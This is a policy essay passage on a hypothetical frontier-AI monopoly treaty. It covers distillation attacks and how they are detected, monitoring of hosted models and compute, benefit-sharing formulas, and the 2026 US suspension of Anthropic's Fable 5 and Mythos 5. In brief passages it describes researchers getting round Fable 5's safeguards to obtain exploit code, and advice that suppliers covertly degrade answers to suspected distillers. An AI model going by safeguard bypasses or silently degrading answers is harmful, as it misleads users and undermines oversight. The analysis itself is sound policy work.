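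Some of it happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American security agencies later accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

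It is unclear how much this helped. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it gives a country its own model, which nobody abroad can switch off.

Suppliers can make distillation harder. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source cited by The Business Times. But other Chinese developers switched to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A development monopoly would leave no other frontier supplier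 to switch to, so a consortium could probably control distillation better than today's companies do.

The monopolist would enforce this line by watching its customers. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests about a narrow set of abilities, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. A country that used a hosted model to write exercises for every school, or to translate its national archives, might produce a similar pattern. It would need a way to declare such projects in advance, and could no longer use the model anonymously.

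A recipient government might also lose some confidence in the answers. In September 2026 the American agencies advised developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, as MeriTalk reported. This may be reasonable against a fraudulent account, but a wrongly suspected ministry could receive worse answers without knowing it. An access treaty should rule this out for recipient governments and require the supplier to refuse openly. Smaller restrictions affect everyone. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that one of Anthropic's safeguards stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation.

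### AI research done by the supplied model

A country with hosted access could also use the model to work on better training methods. It would need neither the weights nor a large training run, and any improvements would make every compute threshold less effective. Barnett regards models that can automate AI research as dangerous even if they could do no direct harm, because running them could be enough to drive rapid progress.

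AI already helps with some of this work. Epoch AI examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and estimated how much effort each contribution would have taken. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This evidence covers only programming at one company, but much of AI research is programming.

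The key question is how much a country could discover without computing power for experiments. If new methods have to be tested in large training runs, a country with an excellent hosted model but only a few hundred chips would have plenty of ideas and no good way to test them. Epoch AI considers this bottleneck plausible but the evidence for it shaky. In another Epoch report, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. So control of chips would probably slow this kind of research, but nobody knows by how much.

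It is also the hardest route to monitor. Someone would have to examine the content of requests, and a request to speed up a calculation may come from an AI developer, a bank or a weather service. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Companies already screen for requests for help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how thoroughly.

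The recipient would have to let a foreign body read some of its most valuable technical work. The supplier could instead train the model to refuse AI research, but the model would probably also refuse a good deal of ordinary software engineering. The problem would get worse if the consortium built AGI, which by definition could do AI research. By selling unrestricted access to it, the consortium would be supplying the ability it wanted to keep to itself.

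### Computers that switch from running models to training them

A country could use chips supplied for running models to train one instead. The risk seems fairly low because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, but heavy use by tens of millions of people could still require a very large number. If the consortium supplied 100,000 chips for that purpose, the country would have the cluster in the earlier example, which could reach 10^27 operations in four to ten months.

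A developer can benefit from computing power without owning any chips. Chinese companies rented advanced American chips in data centres outside China until a US rule restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is good evidence that companies were using rented computing power to develop AI, and that a supplier can slow development by withdrawing it.

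One solution is to supply chips that are bad at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that users could easily repurpose some of today's specialised chips, so manufacturers would have to make future ones deliberately inefficient for training. Another approach is to link ordinary chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a model does, according to Scher and colleagues. They would also let inspectors measure power and heat, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work.

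These limits fit big models less neatly, because big models have to run across many linked chips. Kimi K3 needs at least sixty-four, and a country could keep only sixteen without registering them. A country that wanted to run a model of this size at home would therefore have to admit inspectors, even if it never trained anything. It would also have less freedom to change its software, and its machines might be unsuitable for other scientific work. It could instead use a compute bank like the one MAGIC might offer. The country would then host no chips, and the operator could check every job, but the country would depend on the operator as it would on the supplier of a hosted model.

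### What a strict monopoly can allow

| Form of access | Main route into development | What someone must monitor | What the recipient loses | Fits a strict monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that is weak at AI research | Distillation | Accounts and patterns of use | Anonymity, some bulk uses | Yes |
| Hosted model that is good at AI research | Better training methods | The content of requests, and chips for experiments | Secrecy of technical work | Only with intrusive monitoring |
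| Fine-tuning on the supplier's computers | Upgrading the model | Data and size of each job | Control over its data | Yes |
| Computing power for approved models | Switching to training | Networks, power use and workloads | Free choice of software | Yes, with inspectors |
| Domestic copy in sealed machines | Theft of the weights, then further training | The seals and the machines | Free adaptation | Perhaps, if the seals hold |
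| Downloadable weights | Further training, distillation and research | Every cluster that could run the model | Privacy, even for small computers | No |
| Chips without supervision | Training | Nothing, by definition | Nothing | No |

Under this arrangement, the consortium can also share money and finished products, such as a new drug, because neither gives a country a model to build on. It cannot offer a frontier model's weights for download, because it would immediately lose track of them, and inspectors would have to monitor small computers everywhere to enforce any limit on their use.

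Hosted access is hard to classify as either using AI or building it. It protects the weights, and a sole supplier has a decent chance of controlling distillation. But as the models get better at AI research, the consortium would have to monitor its customers more closely, supply weaker models, or accept that some customers will work out how to build their own. A country deciding whether to sign should ask which of these the consortium would choose, because closer monitoring or weaker models would make the access less valuable, and letting customers learn to build their own would end the monopoly.

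A looser monopoly, in which the consortium only wanted to stay ahead, could offer countries more. It could release the weights of older models and let countries keep them and adapt them freely, provided that those models could not do much AI research and nobody could easily make them dangerous. The recipients would still always be behind. Under a strict monopoly, in which nobody else may come near the frontier, even releasing old models is risky, because with tenfold yearly progress an old model and a modest cluster could be a good start on a new one.

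## Deciding what each country receives

Under a strict monopoly, the consortium could still offer other countries hosted models, supervised computing power, finished products such as new drugs, and money. A treaty has to settle how much of this each country gets and on what terms. Dennis and colleagues divide the possible benefits into the resources that AI developers need (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the revenue from those systems. How much a country gains from these benefits depends largely on what it already has. For example, a bank in São Paulo might gain a lot from hosted access to the world's best model, but a village clinic without reliable electricity would gain little.

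### How unevenly people use AI in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figure was 27.5 per cent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1. Use grew by 20 per cent in the North and 18 per cent in the South, so the gap widened mostly because the North started from a higher level.

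The United Arab Emirates led the ranking with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore and Norway. The United States, home to most frontier developers, came 21st with 31.3 per cent. AI can therefore be widely used in a country without a frontier developer, which supports the economic case for access. But the leaders are rich countries with good networks. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that fewer than one in ten working-age people used AI in 2025 in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia.

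The table gives Microsoft's figures for what people need before they can use AI.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About 31 per cent of internet users in the North use AI, compared with about 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access, and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as its current users, about 21 per cent of its people would use AI, which would close nearly half of the gap with the North. This calculation is rough because the AI figures cover only people aged 15 to 64, and the last people to come online may be poorer and less likely to use AI.

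Language also affects how much a country uses AI. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. In Japan and South Korea, use rose by more than a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks better models were part of the reason. On one standard test, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese on a harder version. Government policy also changed in Japan, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth there came from models getting better at Japanese. And Malawi's Chichewa lacks the enormous written record and wealthy customers that Japanese has.

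These figures probably understate the inequality. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a pupil who asked a free chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Microsoft also extrapolates from data on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that coverage is weaker in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

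### The case for leaving it to the market

One objection to any scheme for sharing benefits is that companies will spread AI anyway because they want customers, and there is good evidence for this. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). But middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Dennis and colleagues add that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, and that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier.

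The World Bank also thinks poor countries can gain a great deal from "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks that work over text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It estimates that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits".

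However, markets leave gaps. In January 2025, people in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, North Korea and Syria could not officially use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Companies also have little commercial reason to improve their models in languages whose speakers can barely pay. Access to a chatbot also does not provide electricity, schools or competent public administration. Weak management and institutions limit what countries gain from AI even where people can get it, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

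The bigger problem is that all the encouraging evidence comes from a competitive market, and the access bargain would end competition at the frontier. Companies could still compete below the compute threshold, but they could keep selling nearly everything they sell now, including small AI, only if the threshold were loose, such as Forethought's 10^27 operations. The objection is therefore fairly strong for cheap tools under a loose threshold, and weak for frontier models. A drafter can probably leave the cheap tools to companies and focus on frontier access and on the power lines and networks that model sellers have little reason to build.

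The World Bank recommends that developing countries adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and over time advance towards building frontier models themselves. The treaty would permanently forbid the last step. The Bank also advises countries to make sure their systems work with several suppliers, but under the treaty there would be only one supplier of frontier models.

### Sharing computing power, skills and data

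The simplest way to share computing power is to pool it. Governments could jointly fund a shared set of computers, as European states fund the particle-physics laboratory CERN, and give researchers and companies in poorer countries time on them. Or they could subsidise commercial cloud services. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between renting out bare machines, on which customers can build almost anything, and renting out a platform with tools already installed. A consortium would prefer the platform, because customers could more easily use bare machines to train models.

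A prepared platform is also easier to use, but somebody still has to build the hospital booking system or the crop-disease app that runs on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that resources of this kind are worth much less separately than together. Chips are of little use without engineers, and engineers leave if they have no work. By one count from 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A monopoly could make this emigration worse, since everyone who wanted to do frontier research would have to work for the consortium. The consortium could help by opening laboratories in recipient countries, though it would worry about leaked secrets and the latent capacity those laboratories created.

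Data is unusual because the recipient often has it and the consortium needs it. A model can't learn Chichewa well without Chichewa text and speech. Volunteers and companies have begun collecting training data in under-represented languages, and Cohere's Aya project covered dozens of them. A country could also put its archives and recordings into a data trust, which would license them to the developer for a percentage of the revenue. But under a monopoly the trust would have only one frontier buyer, so the treaty should set the percentage in advance.

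Such exchanges call for some caution. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe a similar bargain in global health, where poorer countries provide genetic resources for research and expect to share in the results, but usually do not get the pandemic-related products that result. Technology transfer also ran into problems under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for green projects in developing countries, where many suppliers attached intellectual-property terms that made the equipment hard to adapt to local conditions.

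The remaining development resource on Dennis and colleagues' list is training methods. A strict monopoly rules out sharing them, because better methods make any compute threshold less effective. An access bargain therefore restricts development resources more than the other two kinds of benefit, even though development resources do the most for a country's independence.

### Getting a hosted model to the people who would use it

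A finished application, such as a chatbot, reaches people faster than an API. An API allows more adaptation but needs local programmers. Both require dependable internet connections but no large data centre in the country.

Reliable electricity and internet access are scarce in the places that might benefit most. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, according to the World Bank. Dennis and colleagues cite a study in which 47 per cent of the region's city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural people. Women in the region were 37 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet. If a treaty promised Malawi unlimited use of a frontier model tomorrow, most of the early benefit would go to educated people in the cities.

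The treaty could set aside part of each country's benefits for power and internet connections until, say, 90 per cent of schools and clinics are online. Dennis and colleagues regard digital infrastructure as one of the safest things to fund immediately, since it is useful without AI and adds little to AI's dangers. Power lines also do not help anyone train a frontier model in secret, which is an advantage for the consortium. But for the same reason, a government that could otherwise build frontier AI would be unlikely to accept them as a substitute for doing so.

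Governments also have to prepare their own services. A tax office with paper records has to scan them before a model can check them for errors, and officials need to know when to distrust an answer. If each ministry has to work this out alone, a generous allowance may go largely unused, and the consortium could later cite the low use as a reason to cut it.

### The same model or an older one

Forethought's draft leaves the consortium to decide which models outsiders get, and how soon. A guarantee of "the same model that members use" would be easy to evade, because the consortium could serve the same weights with less computing power for each question, stricter filters and slower replies. A drafter should instead define the quality of the service, and let independent testers put the same questions to the members' version and the recipients' version. The consortium would probably still insist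 that the recipients' version be poor at AI research.

An older model is safer to share because members will already have found many of its faults, and it is likely to be less dangerous if someone misuses it. How much a country loses by receiving an older model depends on how it is used. A six-month delay might hardly matter to a hospital that uses the model to read X-rays, but it would matter to a software company bidding against an American rival, and to people defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest model.

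Any delay in the treaty should be measured in months, not versions. Suppose the consortium releases a new model every six months and recipients are always one version behind, which puts them six months behind. If the consortium then pauses for two years on safety grounds, recipients stay on the older model for the whole pause. With a fixed six-month delay, they would catch up six months into it. Such a pause could easily happen, since pausing is one of the main reasons for having a monopoly.

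The treaty also has to specify when the delay begins. Under Forethought's draft, deploying a model is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, and the consortium could use a model internally for a long time before holding that vote. Starting the delay when any member first uses the model for something other than testing would remove much of the temptation to postpone the vote.

Security is a reason to share some results immediately. If a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the consortium can give every country the fix while withholding the model. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would harm everyone. The same reasoning applies to software that both members and recipients depend on, though members' intelligence agencies might prefer to keep a few of the flaws secret.

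### Price and rationing

In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, which was at most $1,145 a year. Many digital businesses, including Netflix and Microsoft, charge less in poorer countries, but Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that did. If one did, users in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and companies that were losing money had little room for discounts.

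A consortium could manage this more easily. It would have no frontier competitor to undercut its high prices in rich countries. It could also sell only to governments or registered national providers, which would make cheating harder. The treaty could cap prices for poor countries at the cost of running the model, similar to the charge for nuclear explosions under Article V, and let richer customers pay for development.

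A low price does not help recipient countries if the consortium lacks the computing power to meet their requests. Suppose it can answer 100 million requests an hour, while members want 90 million and recipients want 30 million. If members come first, recipients get 10 million, a third of what they asked for. If everyone takes the same proportional cut, recipients get 25 million. An auction would favour whoever could pay most. Forethought's draft does not cover how to divide scarce capacity, and a recipient that had negotiated a good price could still be served last.

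Equal cuts also need a baseline. If the consortium starts from what countries request, they will request too much, as the buyers of American uranium enrichment did in 1974. Starting from past use would preserve today's inequality. A quota based on population is fairer, but countries with poor networks could not use all of theirs. They might sell the unused part back at a fixed price, which would give a country without enough electricity some money to build power stations. A treaty would need to cap these sales, because a government short of cash might otherwise sell access its citizens could have used.

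The consortium could also ration by purpose, serving hospitals, emergency services and power grids everywhere before any commercial customer. A shortage would then delay an advertising campaign in a member country before it delayed a diagnosis in Ethiopia. But the consortium would have to know what each request was for, and every customer would have a reason to call its work essential. A short list of registered institutions would be easier to check than millions of individual requests.

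### Military and police use

Forethought's draft does not restrict how a recipient's army or police may use the service. A treaty that did not cover these uses would leave the consortium to decide case by case.

A complete ban on military use would be simple to state, but countries might not accept it, because the members' armed forces would presumably go on using frontier AI. It would also remove the help with cyber defence that might persuade a country to sign. Dennis and colleagues consider leaving out only the abilities most relevant to national security, but expect this to be difficult and to make the shared system less useful. For instance, finding vulnerabilities in a country's own network takes much the same skill as finding them in another country's.

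A more workable rule would list forbidden uses, such as choosing targets for weapons or attacking foreign networks, and apply equally to members and recipients. If members refused to be bound, recipients would at least know that before signing.

If police can use the service, a government might turn it on its own people. A model that helps detectives sort evidence in a fraud case can also help a security service track journalists. The consortium could refuse requests that look like mass surveillance, but to do this reliably it would have to read police files. Countries with independent courts might reasonably object to that, and those without them might object more strongly. As a compromise, the consortium could let police use the service only for listed tasks and have a domestic court or auditor check the files and report breaches, but this works only where the courts are independent.

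### Who gets the money

Money is the easiest benefit for a country to use. A country with no data centres, few engineers and unreliable electricity can still spend it on building power lines or paying nurses. Governments could tax AI companies and add the revenue to foreign aid, or companies could promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinary profits, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. An international fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

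Voluntary promises have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns so that any excess would go to its non-profit parent, but later moved to drop the cap because investors disliked it. Equity written into a treaty should be more dependable, because recipients would be owed the money as shareholders.

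Forethought's draft sets aside 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. To estimate what each country would receive, suppose that the consortium makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and pays it all out, that 190 countries with a total population of 8 billion are in good standing, and that members also share in the 10 per cent, as the draft allows.

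Each half is then worth $50 billion. The equal half gives each of 190 countries about $263 million, and the other half comes to $6.25 per person for 8 billion people.

| Country | Equal share | Share by population | Total | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island of 100,000 people | $263 million | $0.6 million | $264 million | About $2,600 |
| Country of 5 million | $263 million | $31 million | $294 million | $59 |
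| Country of 50 million | $263 million | $313 million | $576 million | $11.50 |
| India, 1.45 billion | $263 million | $9.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.40 |

These sums are very small for most people, even though they assume an annual profit of $1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned. In the country of 50 million, a person's annual share would not have paid for one month of moderate API use at early 2025 prices, and it would replace few lost wages. To give everyone in the world $1,000 a year from a 10 per cent stake, the consortium would need annual profits of $80 trillion, about two-thirds of current world output. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, although it would have paid for its shares.

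Actual payments could easily be lower. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and wants the consortium to pay for even bigger ones. A consortium that spent all its income on training would have no profit to share. A drafter could protect recipients by giving them a percentage of revenue or a minimum annual payment.

Recipients should also compare the profit share with a lower price. Under this formula, India would receive about 0.93 per cent of the profits. If Indian customers generated more than that share, which seems likely for such a large market, India would be better off with lower prices for everyone and no consortium profit. A country that used very little AI would prefer high prices and a dividend.

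The formula is most generous to small states. Compared with dividing the whole 10 per cent by population, the half shared equally helps any country with fewer than about 42 million people, the average for 190 countries, and hurts every larger one. This may win many signatures for little money, and every country that signs is one fewer place for a secret data centre. But it does little to persuade the countries that might otherwise build frontier AI. India's share would be around 0.2 per cent of its economic output. The Emirates would get roughly $330 million, which is trivial for a government that already spends billions on AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand much better terms, including the means to develop frontier systems at home.

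The main alternative to dividing the money by country or population is to divide it by need. If the whole $100 billion went to the 5.6 billion people the World Bank counts in low- and middle-income countries, each would get about $18. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $143, enough to make a real difference to a family. Giving the money to the poorest would do far more good per dollar than sending it to Norway, but it would leave even less for the middle-income countries whose restraint matters most, and governments would argue about how to measure need.

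Whatever the formula, somebody has to decide who receives the money inside each country. Paying governments is easier, but some would steal the money or spend it on their supporters. Paying people directly, for example through mobile-phone accounts, avoids this and is well tested in aid programmes. However, governments might resent a foreign body distributing large sums to their citizens. Since a government has to sign the treaty and keep the promise not to build frontier AI, it will probably insist on receiving at least part of the payment.

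## How dependable access to American AI models was in 2026

Nobody has yet guaranteed any country access to frontier AI, so the closest evidence is how reliable access was without a guarantee. In 2026 the US government cut all foreigners off from one American developer's two newest models, asked another to delay a public launch, and asked companies not to share unreleased models with Britain's official testers. It also restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad. Most of the lost access was restored within weeks, but no foreign user had a right to it.

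### The June suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed risky requests, such as those about hacking, to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to invited organisations for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.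 Its older models stayed available.

Foreign customers had no warning of the order, but Anthropic had a little. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy describes a day of tense calls beforehand between the company and senior officials.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Invited organisations |
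| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions, with wider access still under discussion |

The first relaxation of the controls, on 26 June, favoured Americans. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to the US companies and agencies on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5 in the letter. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

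Fable 5 was unavailable for about eighteen days. Many cloud-computing contracts promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows just under nine hours of interruption a year. Eighteen days is about 49 times that limit.

The model was also a little harder to use when it came back, because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocked the technique behind the government's complaint more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the US government computing power for its research and expanded early access to important new models. Foreign customers were not part of the talks, though they were also subject to the new filter.

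### What foreign users lost

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off Fable 5, a model that British companies were testing and British hospitals were piloting. The hospitals are unlikely to have come to depend on it in three days. Britain was not exempted, even though its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that had tested the model's safeguards before launch.

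Some allies had little to lose because they had never had access, and nobody was obliged to give it to them. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had shared an earlier version of Mythos since April and that about 200 firms had it by early June. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that no European bank had it, although security experts thought the model could make attacks on banks much more powerful. The European Union was still asking for a copy to study, or at least for some form of access.

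For two weeks, American customers were cut off along with foreign ones. That probably helped the foreign customers, because it gave powerful American companies a reason to press for a quick settlement. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans would have kept the models and the government would have faced less pressure. A consortium that registers its customers by country, as an access treaty would probably require, could cut off one country without disrupting access for anyone else.

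### A private letter with immediate effect

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had sent such letters before, including to Nvidia about chips for China (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). But this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

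The procedure has few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore did not have to formally approve an order that cut off every ally.

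The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter applied to all foreigners, but the rule it cited was about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The user receives answers but never sees the weights, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department's best reply might be that users can distil a model from its answers, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

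These doubts did not keep the service running. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. A software company sued on 23 June, eleven days into the suspension, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A country that relied on courts in the supplier's country would face the same problem, because even a winning case could easily take longer than the cut-off.

### How much of this was about safety?

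Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic itself had warned in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely.

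The dispute is over how serious the finding was. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that Commerce makes such assessments at that same centre.

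The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes the motives for the June order harder to judge. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

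Two weeks later, however, the administration did ask OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and officials approved a general launch around 8 July. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot fully explain the government's restrictions. OpenAI's foreign customers lost less than Anthropic's, because they waited longer for a new model but kept the ones they had.

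A safety concern probably triggered the June order, and the feud may have affected how harshly officials responded. Safety does not explain the nationality rule well, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. More likely, officials used export law because it was available and fast, and that law applies only to foreigners. Semafor also reports an American worry that Mythos had gone to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China, a security concern about the customer rather than the model.

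The motive for a suspension makes no difference to a hospital that has lost its service, but it matters to someone drafting a treaty. The drafter can require evidence of a dangerous flaw before a suspension and set a test for ending it, but such a test would not have settled a quarrel between a president and a company.

### Trusted partners

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban, mainly in conversations with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. This difference is important because a partner government might pass access on to its hospitals and banks, whereas a scheme for companies would let Washington choose which ones got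 access.

French President Emmanuel Macron planned to push for European access (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). At the summit, G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on AI and asked finance officials and regulators to work on its economic effects, but the partner scheme was still under discussion (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules, but that produced nothing binding either (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

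Macron said he expected progress within weeks, but there is no public record of a scheme that gives any country access as a partner. The "trusted partners" in Lutnick's letter nine days after the summit were all American institutions. When the controls were later lifted, the allies regained access to Fable 5, but as ordinary customers with no promise about the next model.

A US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early access. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump. The article warns that he could secretly give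 early access to one American political party and not the other. He could also secretly give it to one allied government and not another.

Companies were eager to join, but outsiders could not tell what the membership rules were, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explained that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

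A country cannot plan around a status without knowing its conditions. Even the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which no country has used, has public eligibility requirements.

### Early access for Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse, often before their release. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute early access to new models. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed this request. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so early access had not ended for good.

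The Telegraph's account, as Reuters relayed it, includes no reason for the original request, so it is unclear whether the motive was security or politics. It was only a request, but the developers had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government, and Kessler had told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

Early testing is a small part of access, but a country that lost it would have to rely on the supplier, or the supplier's government, to tell it whether a model was safe for hospitals and power companies. It would also have less time to repair its own software before attackers could use the same model. Britain is a close American ally with perhaps the most experienced government testers outside the United States, but an American official could still interrupt its early access with a request.

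### Chips in other countries' data centres

On 19 November, an American rule on rented computing power took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them.

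This case differs from the June suspension in two ways. The government acted through a published rule, which data-centre owners can read and plan for, and it targeted a rival's AI industry, so the purpose is fairly clear.

The rule also applies to data centres outside the United States and China. An owner in a third country may have paid for the building, power supply and chips and still need American permission to keep certain customers. A recipient country that negotiated for domestic computing power because it believed nobody could interfere with machines on its own soil would have to check what conditions came with the chips.

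### What carries over to a consortium

These cases suggest that depending on one government is riskier for access to frontier models than for access to less capable ones. The June order removed the two newest models but left older ones available, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so only users who needed the best model were left without a suitable one. The cases also show that a country can lose access without having done anything wrong, since nobody accused Britain or France of misusing Fable 5.

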